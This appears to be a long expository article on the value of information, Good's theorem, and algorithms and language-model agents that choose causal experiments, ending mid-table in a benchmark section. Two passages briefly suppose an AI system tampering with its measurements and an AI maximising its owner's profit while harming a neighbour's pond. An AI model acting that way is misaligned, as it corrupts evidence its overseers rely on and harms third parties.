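Skyrms reports that Paul Graves extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, meaning observations that only make a proposition more or less likely, such as a glance at a plot in bad light. The argument requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities that the person expects to hold later. The trial meets this condition, since 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 is 0.6, apart from rounding. Skyrms points out that the same reasoning covers someone who gets no new observation and only thinks about the problem for longer, as long as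 she trusts her thinking to meet this condition.

These are all averages, weighted by the farmer's own probabilities before she sees the result. If the additive works but the trial happens to come out negative, she would have done better without the trial.

### Bits and payoffs

*Information gain* measures an experiment differently. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses from seeing a result, in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

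H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* explains the idea with the game of Twenty Questions, where the most efficient question splits the remaining probability roughly in half.

The farmer starts with H(0.6) = 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A positive trial would leave her with 0.55 bits and a negative one with 0.63, for an average of 0.58. The trial therefore yields about 0.39 bits of information.

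Using this quantity to choose experiments goes back to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley, which Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, cite among the roots of Bayesian experimental design. They calculate it by taking the uncertainty about the result and subtracting the part that would remain even if the truth were known. For the farmer's trial that is 0.96 − 0.57, again 0.39 bits. Their program uses the measure to choose which question about a causal graph to ask a human expert, for cases where interventions are expensive or ethically constrained.

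Now suppose that adopting an additive that does not work gains the farmer 5 instead of losing her 60, perhaps because the merchant pays a small rebate. The trial has the same error rates and still provides 0.39 bits. But neither the trial nor perfect information would be worth anything to her, because adopting is better than rejecting whether or not the additive works.

A less extreme change has almost the same effect. If failure costs her 10, perfect information is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, but the trial is still worthless because she should adopt the additive even after a negative result, when she has a 16% chance of gaining 100 and an 84% chance of losing 10. Evidence has value only if it is strong enough to change a decision, and the strength required depends on the payoffs.

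A less informative trial can be worth more. If the farmer had started with a probability of 0.375 and the same payoffs, she would have been indifferent between adopting and rejecting. The same trial would then yield 0.37 bits instead of 0.39, but it would be worth 26.25, about twice as much as before. With the original probability, on a farm a thousand times larger, the trial would be worth 13,200 and still yield 0.39 bits.

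Bits are still a useful measure because, as *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) notes, a scientist designing an experiment cannot normally be expected to have a clear utility function. Someone who works out how a cell regulates a gene does not know which drugs, crops or later experiments will depend on the answer. Information gain can also be interpreted exactly as a payoff. Suppose a forecaster earns log₂ q points, where q is the probability she gave to what turns out to be true. Her best policy is to report her real probabilities, and seeing the result of the farmer's trial first would raise her expected score by 0.39. Maximising information gain therefore makes sense for a person or AI system whose aim is an accurate set of probabilities. It can waste money when the aim is a good harvest, because it spends the budget on whatever is most uncertain, whether or not the harvest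 depends on it. Many algorithms that choose causal interventions maximise information gain.

### Experiments that are worth more together

The value of two experiments together is not generally the sum of their separate values. Suppose a laboratory's test for the additive is perfect, but its report contains only a code, 1 or 2, and the key to the codes is in another office. Either code is equally likely to stand for "works". The report alone leaves the farmer at 60%, because she can't read it. The key alone gives her no information about her additive. Each is worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 24. If each costs 10, buying both leaves her 4 better off, but a farmer or a program that considers one purchase at a time will buy neither.

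Howard's best-known illustration was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Suppose the costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is then 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the costs before bidding would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two, because knowing the costs is more useful when the company also knows what bid it has to beat.

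The values of two experiments can also overlap. If two trials would always give the same result, doing both is worth no more than doing one. A program that plans a series of experiments therefore has to evaluate combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Valuing experiments one by one takes much less computation, but it can miss cases like the code and its key.

### Experiments that change what they study

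Good's argument assumes that the result is free and that obtaining it changes nothing else. Skyrms specifies the second assumption as two conditions. The experiment must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, and the acts available afterwards must be equivalent to those available before. He illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

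Factories face the same difficulty. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a buyer can inspect any number of items from a lot of 1,000 before deciding whether to accept it. They note that if inspection destroys the items, its cost must include the good ones lost. Inspecting all 1,000 would then reveal exactly how many were defective, but it would destroy the whole lot.

An intervention always changes something, since that is what distinguishes it from an observation. The value of information covers only the benefit that comes through the later decision. Anything else that the intervention does needs a separate entry:

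net value = value of information + expected direct effects − cost of running it

If the farmer's trial has a 1% chance of doing damage of 500, for example by poisoning a pond, its expected direct effect is −5, and its net value falls from 3.2 to 13.2 − 5 − 10 = −1.8. The trial is no longer worth running, even though its result would be just as informative as before.

Direct effects can also be good. If the treated test plots make up 5% of the farmer's land and earn their share of the average payoff, they bring in 0.05 × 36 = 1.8, just enough to break even again. If the additive stays in the soil, the farmer will later be choosing for land that the trial has changed. Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the probabilities of the states do not depend on the choice of experiment. When an intervention has lasting effects, those probabilities have to describe the world after do(experiment).

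The damage may depend on the answer to the question. Raiffa and Schlaifer remark that their method needs only trivial changes when the cost of an experiment depends on the true state. Suppose that only additives that don't work can poison a pond, and that 2.5% of them do, so the overall chance is still 1%. A poisoned pond would then show that the additive doesn't work. If, among additives that don't work, poisoning is independent of the trial's result, this evidence would correct a few false positives and add 0.4 × 0.025 × 0.2 × 60 = 0.12 to the experiment's value, which is small compared with the expected damage of 5.

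The trial is worth running only if the chance of damage is below 0.64%, and the farmer is unlikely to know that chance well. To be 95% confident from experience alone that it is below 0.64%, she would need about 470 trials in a row without an accident. An AI system that has run 50 harmless experiments has therefore learned very little about a risk this small. It would need to base its estimate on something else, such as the chemistry of the additive or the distance to the pond.

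A cheaper and safer source of information may be better than the trial. An agronomist who judges additives correctly three times out of four, whether or not they work, would provide only 0.18 bits of information, and her answer would be worth 3. If she charges 1, asking her leaves the farmer 2 better off. The trial would leave the farmer 3.2 better off if it carried no risk of damage, but because it does, the farmer should ask the agronomist.

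### Results that mislead

Good's theorem also assumes that the decision maker will use the result correctly and knows that they will. Skyrms gives two fanciful examples of people who should not expect to gain from free information because they fail this condition. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who interprets every result properly and then picks the worst act.

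A mistaken model has a similar effect, and the person who holds it has no warning. Suppose a dry year lowers the share of trials that a working additive passes from 90% to 65%, and the farmer does not know this. She adopts after a positive result and rejects after a negative one, which is worth 0.6 × 0.65 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 34.2. That is less than the 36 she would have had without the trial, even if the trial was free. Had she known the true rate, she would have ignored a negative result as too weak to act on and kept her 36.

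She still calculated that the trial was worth 13.2, and she cannot detect her mistake using the theorem. An AI system that computes the value of its experiments from a wrong causal model has the same problem. It may also have reasons to tamper with the measurements, and if it does, the results are no longer evidence about the additive.

Good's proof also requires a single number for every probability, but some people doubt that a rational person must have one and would represent ignorance by a range. In the example of the laboratory's coded report, the farmer might have no idea how likely code 1 is to mean "works", so she considers every probability from 0 to 1 instead of settling on 50%. Before reading the report, she puts the chance that the additive works at exactly 60%. After reading it, she can only say that the chance is somewhere from 0 to 1, whichever code she saw, because it depends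 entirely on the key. Theorists call this widening *dilation*.

If she chooses the option with the best worst case, then without the report she adopts the additive, for an expected payoff of 36. Once she has read the report, the worst case for adopting is −60, so she rejects the additive and gets 0. Reading the report lowers her expected payoff by 36 even though the report is free, so she would give up some of that payoff to avoid seeing it.

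One reply is that the decision rule is at fault, and that a farmer who knows she cannot read the code should ignore it. She could promise herself to do that, but following her rule would later require her to break the promise. Someone who settles on any single probability for the key avoids this problem, though she may have no grounds for the number. An AI system with poorly founded probabilities must choose between a guarantee based on invented numbers and a cautious rule under which free information can do harm.

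### Results that other people react to

The farmer's payoffs may depend on who else sees the result. Suppose the trial is public and the merchant raises the price by 30 whenever the result is positive. The farmer still adopts after a positive result, but her plan is now worth 49.2 − 0.62 × 30 = 30.6, which is less than she would get by buying at the old price without a trial. Any increase above 21.3 makes a free public trial worse for her than no trial. A private trial would still be worth 13.2 to her.

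*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes stranger cases. In one, a reliable predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects you to look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she expects you to look, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you conclude that she expected it and take the black box. Judged before you look, that plan is worth only $0.50 on average. Looking hurts you even though the weather doesn't affect the money, because you treat your own decision to look as evidence of what she predicted and choose a box accordingly.

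In another case, someone would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography but can read a summary of the plot first. Knowing the villain would spoil the novel, so the reader prefers not to know. This seems to be more a failure of Skyrms's condition that the available acts stay equivalent than an objection to the theorem, since reading a novel with a known ending is a different experience. Learning information about oneself often changes one's experience in a similar way. A patient may rationally decline a genetic test for an untreatable disease if she would rather live without knowing the result.

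The theorem also depends on how the decision maker evaluates acts. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, whether or not it causes them. Skyrms shows that this theory can recommend refusing free information. In the example, you can take either a closed box alone or both the box and $1,000 in plain view beside it. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. She offers to let you look inside before you choose, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. If you follow evidential decision theory, you refuse, because you know that after looking you would take both, whatever you saw, so looking is evidence that the closed box is empty.

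### Costs and benefits to other people

The pond in the farmer's trial may belong to a neighbour. The trial looks worth 3.2 if she counts only her own payoffs, which exclude the damage to the pond, but counting the neighbour's loss in full lowers the value to −1.8. The formula does not specify whose payoffs to include in U, so an AI system instructed to maximise its owner's profit could apply the theory correctly and still run the trial.

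Leaving other people out of the calculation can also make a trial look too expensive. Suppose the farmer publishes the result, and nine other farmers face the same decision with the same payoffs. Suppose also that the additive works on their land if it works on hers. The result is then worth 10 × 13.2 = 132 to the ten farmers, while the trial costs 10 and has an expected damage of 5. Even a trial that cost 50 would be worth running for the group, although no farmer would pay for it alone.

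Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a way to measure the different effects of an experiment on one scale. A clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug may measure the value of that decision by the number of patients cured. The most important drawback of further testing is then its effect on the number cured during the experiment, which can be added to the number cured as a result of the decision. The director can put side effects on the same scale by asking how many extra cures the drug would need to deliver before he would accept them.

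Adding values up in this way works only if utility is close to linear in the common unit over the whole range, and for very large losses it usually is not. The farmer with savings of 100 and logarithmic utility cannot absorb a loss of 500. As her wealth approaches zero, her utility falls without limit, so she would not accept even a tiny chance of ruin for any finite gain. Taken literally, this would rule out driving to market, which carries a small risk of ruin. Counting ruin as an ordinary loss of 100 is no better, because she could not earn the money back. An irreversible outcome needs a value of its own, and people may reasonably disagree about what it should be.

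A common scale also does not settle who may impose a risk on others. The ten farmers gain a total of 122 from the published trial after paying its cost of 10, but the neighbour with the pond bears all of the risk and, if he grows nothing, gets none of the gain. Compensation could change that if he would accept it. Whether his agreement is necessary is an ethical question that the calculation does not answer.

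The argument from Raiffa and Schlaifer, Howard and Good therefore justifies only those experiments whose value outweighs all their drawbacks, including any harm they may do to anyone. Running more experiments does not in itself make an agent more rational, and an agent that already knows enough to choose well may do best to run no more.

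## How algorithms choose the next intervention

Someone who decides that an experiment is worth its cost still has to choose which variable to set. *Active causal discovery* means learning a causal graph by choosing interventions, usually under a limited budget. Most algorithms for it repeat a loop:

1. List candidate causal graphs and give each one a probability based on the data so far.
2. Work out what each graph predicts for each intervention on offer.
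3. Score each intervention by how much its result should help.
4. Run the intervention with the highest score.
5. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the graphs that predicted the result and lower that of the others.
6. Stop if one graph is probable enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### Choosing between three graphs

Three graphs fit the farmers' records equally well: A→B→C, A←B→C and A←B←C, where A is the additive, B the soil and C the yield. If each has a probability of one third, the program's uncertainty about which is correct is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This example assumes that after every intervention the program detects without error whether each of the other two variables responds.

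As the first section showed, setting B makes a different set of variables respond in each graph, so one experiment removes all 1.58 bits. Setting A only separates A→B→C from the other two graphs, so the information gain is

−(1/3) log₂ (1/3) − (2/3) log₂ (2/3) = 0.92 bits

Setting C also gains 0.92 bits, because it separates A←B←C from the other two. A program that maximises information gain sets B.

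Noise lowers these figures and narrows the gap between them. Suppose each of the two readings has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the program sets B, its uncertainty about the pair of readings is 1.824 bits, of which 0.938 would remain even if it knew the graph, so the gain is 0.886 bits.

| Chance that a reading is wrong | Gain from setting B | Gain from setting A or C |
|---|---|---|
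| 0% | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 10% | 0.89 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 20% | 0.48 bits | 0.42 bits |

Measurement error can also change the best choice. If readings are wrong 20% of the time after setting B but only 10% after setting A, the program should set A.

Suppose the program sets B with a 10% error rate, and both A and C appear to respond. That result has a probability of 0.81 in A←B→C and 0.09 in each of the other graphs, so the probability of A←B→C rises from 33% to 82%. The same result from a second experiment would raise it to 98%, and a program with a 95% threshold would then stop experimenting.

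### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that n − 1 experiments are enough to identify any causal graph of n variables, where n is greater than 2, if each experiment randomises one variable. No method with the same restriction can guarantee identifying the graph with fewer experiments, even if it uses earlier results to choose each one.

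An experiment on X shows which variables respond to X. The independences among the remaining variables also show which pairs have a direct link, though not always its direction. If X and Y are directly linked, X causes Y if Y responds, and otherwise Y causes X. With n variables, only one has never been set after n − 1 experiments, and the program has tested each of its links by setting the variable at the other end. After n − 2 experiments, two variables have never been set. If both of them affect all the remaining variables and one of the two also affects the other, the experiments so far have not shown which of the two is the cause.

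The proof assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and faithfulness. It also assumes that the experimenter can set any variable and has enough data to identify every independence without error. Under these assumptions, nine experiments are enough for ten genes with three levels of activity each. A traditional method, which tests each pair of genes while holding all the others fixed, would need up to 45 × 3⁸ = 295,245.

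Setting several variables at once, each at random and independently of the others, reduces the number of experiments further. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) reports that log₂ n + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough for n variables and are necessary in the worst case. For each pair of variables, the plan must include an experiment that sets exactly one of them, which can show the direction of a link. It must also include one that sets neither, or only the other variable, to distinguish an arrow in the opposite direction from no arrow. An experiment that sets both reveals nothing about the link between them.

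One such plan numbers the variables in binary, from 000 to 111 for eight variables. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets exactly one variable of each pair. But all three experiments set variable 111, so the plan needs a fourth, in which the experimenter sets nothing. With seven variables, the number 111 can go unused, and three experiments are enough. Computer scientists call a plan that splits every pair in this way a *separating system*.

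| Variables | Experiments needed, one variable at a time | Experiments needed, any number at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

The last column is often out of reach, because with 1,000 variables each experiment would set about 500 of them. If an experiment can set at most k variables, and k is less than n/2, Eberhardt and colleagues show that

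(n/k − 1) + (n/2k) log₂ k

experiments are enough, which for 64 variables and k = 8 comes to 19. They also claim that this number is necessary in the worst case, but that can't be right. Arrange the 64 variables in an 8 × 8 grid, set seven of the rows one after another, and then do the same with seven of the columns. Any two variables differ in their row or their column, so some experiment sets exactly one of them, and at least ten set neither. This takes 14 experiments.

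These are worst cases, and a lucky choice can do much better, as setting B did for the three graphs. Worst-case bounds are most useful as a standard of comparison. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare a selection algorithm with random choice, which can show that the algorithm does better than chance but gives little idea of how far it falls short of the ideal.

### Selection by information gain

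The first step of the loop, listing every candidate graph, soon becomes impossible as variables are added. In *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*, Murphy reports 25 possible acyclic graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. His program therefore samples the graphs. It starts from one graph, repeatedly proposes to add, remove or reverse an arrow, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes probable graphs appear more often. It also samples the possible results of each intervention, since n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values.

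Murphy's program takes fully observed data on discrete variables and chooses interventions to maximise information gain about the whole graph. He tested it on three simulated networks, where it could set at most two variables at a time. On the networks with 5 and 8 variables, it needed fewer examples to find the structure than random interventions or passive observation did. On the 12-variable network, it did no better than random interventions, and he thought this was probably because the sampling had not run for long enough. He averaged the results over only five or ten runs per network.

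In his tests on the 8-variable network, the passive learner was at first slightly better at predicting undisturbed data, even though its graph was wrong. The learners that had experimented were better at predicting the effects of interventions, especially interventions that set several variables.

Tong and Koller (2001), in *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks*, reduced the search by sampling orderings of the variables, with causes before effects, instead of sampling graphs. Once the order is fixed, a program can consider the causes of each variable separately, and ten variables have only 3.6 million orderings. Their score adds up the uncertainty about the link between each pair of variables. For the three graphs, this sum starts at 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84 bits, more than the true uncertainty of 1.58, because it treats the two links as independent although A→B←C is not among the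 candidates. Murphy considered his own measure better founded and theirs faster to compute. He expected either method to need strong prior knowledge to be practical.

To score one intervention in full, a program has to simulate many possible datasets and redo its analysis for each, which takes up most of the computing time. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* describes a shortcut that scores each experiment as if the laboratory could repeat it until the noise averaged out. The program then needs only one sample of graphs. For each possible target, it groups the sampled graphs by which variables lie downstream of that target, and the score is the entropy of the groups. The noise-free figures of 1.58 and 0.92 bits come from this calculation.

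In simulations the method compared favourably with random choice and two other active methods. Its probabilities for the graphs reflect the noise in earlier data, but its scores for possible interventions leave out noise in the next experiment. It would therefore set B even if readings were wrong 20% of the time after setting B and only 10% of the time after setting A, although the full calculation favours A in that case.

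### Batches and joint interventions

Laboratories often run experiments in parallel, so they have to choose a whole batch before seeing any results. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* starts from the Markov equivalence class and a budget of k single-variable interventions, and looks for the batch that reveals the direction of the most arrows. For the three graphs, setting B always reveals the direction of both arrows. Setting A reveals both only if the graph is A→B→C, because that is the only graph of the three in which A causes B. In the other two cases it reveals one, for an average of 1.33.

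Comparing all possible batches takes too long when there are many variables, so the program builds the batch greedily, adding the intervention that helps most at each step. This works reasonably well because the average number of arrows revealed has diminishing returns, meaning that an intervention adds at least as much to a small batch as it would to a larger batch containing the small one. For any score with this property that never falls as the batch grows, the greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The score is an average over every graph in the class, which takes a long time to compute, so the paper also provides ways to estimate it.

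Sussex, Krause and Uhler (2021), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning*, extend the approach to batches in which each experiment sets up to q variables. The limit matters in genetics because a cell is unlikely to survive if the experimenter disturbs too many genes. Such experiments can reveal up to q times as many arrows, but choosing them is much harder. With 50 genes and five per experiment, the program has to choose a set from about 2.1 million possible experiments.

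Even finding the best single addition to the batch takes too long at that size. Sussex and colleagues approximate the best addition, which lowers the guarantee to about 31% of the best score, minus a small error. In their tests on synthetic graphs and on models of real gene networks, the algorithms did better than both random choice and methods that set one variable at a time. The guarantee assumes unlimited data from each experiment and no hidden common causes.

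### Choosing the value as well as the variable

An experimenter who decides to vary the additive still needs to pick a dose. If the additive works only above 5 kilograms per plot, a trial with 1 kilogram will show no effect. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) observes that earlier methods for active causal discovery chose only which variable to change and typically set its value arbitrarily, for example to zero.

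The CBED algorithm samples complete causal models, including their equations, and favours the intervention for which the models' predictions differ most, beyond the noise each model predicts. A dose can take infinitely many values, so CBED searches for the best one with Bayesian optimisation. It scores a few doses by this measure, fits a curve with error margins to the scores, and next scores a dose where the curve suggests the maximum might be. CBED does all this before anyone runs an experiment.

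CBED assumes that there are no hidden variables, that each experiment sets one variable, and that Gaussian noise is added to each equation. It can also fill a batch by drawing interventions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. This takes much less computation than greedy selection, and in the paper's tests it recovered the graph just as fast. CBED outperformed earlier active methods on simulated linear and nonlinear systems and on DREAM, a set of simulated gene networks. In simulations, an experiment can set a variable to any value, including values too extreme for a real patient or field, although the user can restrict the range.

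### Learned policies

All these programs recalculate their scores at every step. A *learned policy* does most of its computation in advance, by training on many simulated experiments until it can choose the next intervention directly from the data so far. CAASL (2024) trained a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for collecting data from which another program could infer the true graph. In simulations, including one of gene activity in single cells, its choices led to better graphs than alternative strategies did. Such a policy chooses quickly once trained, but the training requires a simulator that resembles the real system.

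Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters as the policy. Unlike most of the methods here, ACE takes the causal graph as given and learns the equations. At each step the model suggests four interventions, and the program ranks them mainly by how much they reduce the error of its estimated equations. Training then makes the model more likely to suggest the best of the four and less likely to suggest the worst.

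Cooper and Velasquez's method, ACE, uses rankings of candidate experiments because the benefit of a typical experiment shrinks about 500-fold as learning proceeds. That shrinkage made a standard reinforcement learning method unstable, while the rankings changed little. On a simulated system of five variables, ACE's total squared error had a median of 0.61, against 1.99 for a Bayesian design method. ACE's results varied widely, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.73 over only five runs. With 30 variables, its error was 1.95, against about 5.8 for random choice and two other simple rules.

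To rank its four suggestions, ACE runs each of them on the simulated system and feeds the resulting data to a copy of its model. In a real laboratory, this would take four experiments for every one that is counted. The comparison "at matched intervention budgets" is therefore fair only if the budget includes all four, or if a good simulator is available for the preliminary tests.

### Answering one question instead of drawing the whole graph

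The merchant's customers want to know whether the additive affects the yield. It does so in only one of the three graphs, A→B→C, and they may not care which of the other two is right. If readings are free of error, setting A and setting B each answer the customers' question completely, providing 0.92 bits about it. Setting B provides another 0.66 bits, which distinguish between the other two graphs.

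With a 10% error rate, the customers should set A, because it yields 0.68 bits about their question, compared with 0.53 for setting B, even though setting B reveals more about the whole graph (0.89 bits). An effect would show in both readings after setting A, whereas after setting B the readings differ less clearly between the graph in which the additive works and the other two. *Active Bayesian causal inference* generalizes this idea. The user specifies a causal question, and the program picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain about its answer, tracking uncertainty about both graphs and equations. It needs everything the Bayesian methods above need, but doesn't run experiments to learn about arrows that are irrelevant to the question.

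Information gain can be a poor score even for a single question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Bivariate Causal Discovery*, argue that it may not measure how reliably an experiment determines the direction of an arrow. Suppose both directions are equally likely. One experiment reveals the direction with certainty half the time and gives no information otherwise, while another always gives an answer that is right 88% of the time. The first has the higher expected information gain, 0.50 bits compared with 0.47, but someone who then had to choose a direction would be wrong 25% of the time with the first and 12% with the second.

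When the aim is a good outcome, the program may not need the graph for its own sake. A *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between options whose average payoffs are unknown. In a *causal bandit*, the options are interventions and a causal graph links them, so trying one can provide information about others. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables may affect the yield, each is "yes" half the time, and nothing causes any of them. Setting one variable at a time gives 20 possible interventions. A program that ignored the graph would divide 1,000 trials among them and get 50 for each. A program that used the graph could observe 1,000 undisturbed plots and get about 500 cases for each intervention, because without confounding, the average yield is the same whether a value is observed or set. This advantage disappears for values that rarely occur on their own, which the program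 has to set.

*Causal Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best variables to set and the best values to set them to, when each trial is expensive. Here too the graph reduces the work. In A→B→C, setting A and B together achieves no more than setting B alone, since A affects C only through B. The basic versions of both methods take the graph as given, so a wrong arrow can cause them to exclude the best intervention. Finding the direct causes of one variable is a narrower goal that still requires some discovery, and Sussex and colleagues cite a 2020 design method for it.

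### Hidden causes and mistaken targets

Every probability in the loop is relative to the list of candidate graphs, so if the true graph is missing, the program divides all the probability among wrong ones. Suppose that B is the score from an accurate soil survey rather than the soil itself, and that farmers judge their soil for themselves. The soil is then a hidden common cause of all three variables. The records look almost the same as before, because plots with the same score have nearly the same soil. But changing the score on the form affects neither the use of the additive nor the yield.

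All three candidate graphs predict at least one response. With a 10% error rate, the program treats the lack of a response as a mistaken reading and assigns 47% to A→B→C and 47% to A←B←C. Repeating the experiment brings both probabilities close to 50%, although both graphs are wrong. Checking the absolute probability of the results would reveal the problem, since three such results in a row have a probability below 0.1% under every candidate graph. The loop as described doesn't include that check, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another.

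Interventions may also miss their target or affect more than one variable. Suppose an experimenter changes the soil (B) by spreading lime, which also protects the crop from a disease. If the true graph is A←B←C, changing the soil should affect use of the additive (A) but not the yield (C). Because the lime also affects the yield, both variables respond, and the program wrongly infers A←B→C. After two experiments it assigns this graph a probability of 98%, and further repetitions only increase that probability.

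Eaton and Murphy, in *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, deal with this by adding each intervention to the graph as a variable. The lime would become a fourth variable, and the program would estimate whether it has arrows to the soil, the yield or both. On measurements of proteins in cells under various treatments, models that learned the targets fitted the data better than models that wrongly assumed the intended targets were the actual ones. Adding variables increases the number of possible graphs, so this method needs more data.

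### Small samples and greedy choice

The bounds on the number of experiments don't cover how large each experiment must be. Suppose an additive raises the share of plots that yield well from 50% to 60%. A trial with 100 plots in each group, judged by the usual 5% significance test, would miss the effect about 70% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 515 plots in each group. A program that leaves out an arrow whenever it finds no significant difference will therefore often miss a real cause.

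The problem is worse in graphs with many arrows. To find out whether two variables are directly linked, a program may have to compare cases in which several other variables have the same values. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the data into 1,024 groups, most of which will be almost empty. Eberhardt and colleagues note that search procedures tend to be unreliable on such graphs for this reason. The ten experiments that are enough for 1,000 variables in theory could require an enormous amount of data.

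Greedy choice fails when two interventions are useful only in combination, like the coded report and its key in the previous section. Suppose seeds in a field grow only with both water and fertiliser, and the field gets neither unless an experimenter adds it. Adding water alone changes nothing, and neither does adding fertiliser alone. A program that builds a joint intervention one variable at a time would give each a score of zero, leaving it no basis for choosing either. The example lacks the diminishing returns that the 63% guarantee requires, and it also violates faithfulness.

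### Designs that allow hidden causes and feedback

Feedback loops undermine the reasoning behind the n − 1 bound. If good soil makes crops heavier and heavy crops improve the soil, setting either variable changes the other. A program that allows only acyclic graphs has to treat one of those results as an error. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, give a climate example in which warming thaws permafrost, which releases greenhouse gases that cause more warming. Unmeasured environmental factors may also affect both temperature and thaw. They note that earlier designs handled either loops or hidden common causes, but not both.

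The method works in four stages. It first uses a separating system to find which variables affect which others, and groups those that affect one another in a loop. It then puts the groups in causal order and runs experiments that identify every arrow. In the third stage, it looks for hidden common causes of variables that have no arrow between them. If two such variables remain correlated when the design has blocked every other connection between them, they must share a hidden cause.

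That test fails for two variables that also have an arrow between them, because the arrow makes them correlated anyway. The fourth stage therefore compares observational data with experimental data. In the merchant's district, 72% of plots whose farmers chose the additive yielded well, but only 60% would yield well if someone assigned the additive. Such a gap shows that there is a hidden cause, once the design has ruled out other explanations.

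Xu and Zhang prove that the method finds all the arrows and all the hidden common causes except those between two variables that directly affect each other. In the worst case, the number and size of its experiments are within logarithmic factors of the minimum needed to find the arrows and the hidden causes of unlinked variables. They also prove that hidden causes and loops together can require more and larger experiments than loops alone. In the unrestricted version, an experiment may set all but one of the variables. Another version limits the size of each experiment, but the limit cannot be arbitrarily small.

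Stronger assumptions can replace some of these experiments. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under certain conditions observational data alone can identify a graph with both feedback loops and hidden causes. The method builds on independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals that relies on assumptions about how the signals are distributed. It does not choose experiments, but it outputs a set of graphs with probabilities, which the first step of the experimental loop requires. An experimenter who doubts the assumptions could start from those probabilities and use the available experiments to test the arrows that depend most on the assumptions.

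## How well language-model agents experiment

The algorithms in the previous section need a fixed set of variables and a formula for scoring interventions. A language model can start from a plain-language description, such as a report that a greenhouse is losing yield, and choose what to test. Researchers have mainly measured this ability in simulated worlds, where a program contains the true causal model and can check answers against it.

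### Repairing a failing system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built simulated production systems, such as greenhouses, bioreactors and data centres, whose output has dropped. An agent has to find the cause and recommend a fix. It reads a report that lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, but cannot see the structural causal model that generates the data. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the loss. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

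In each turn, the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, run code on the data so far, or submit its answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day. That is too little to give the plants enough micronutrients, and the shortage damages their leaves. Raising irrigation to the best setting, 25.6, increases a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because of a hidden confounder, the planting cohort. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so irrigation may do nothing in another greenhouse, and knowing about greenhouses does not help much.

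To grade a fix, the program simulates it on the hidden model. If U is the expected true output, then

benefit = (U(fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

and a negative result counts as zero. A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. If every unit in the greenhouse were typical, a passing fix would have to bring the yield to at least 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the loss by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates, and the direction in which each lever works. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

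The researchers tested 12 models on 54 worlds and ran the three leading models three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable answer in 43% of worlds, its GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, stayed below 4%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs on the same worlds, so a single run can be misleading.

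Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

| Structure | What makes it difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A correlate of the output looks like its cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
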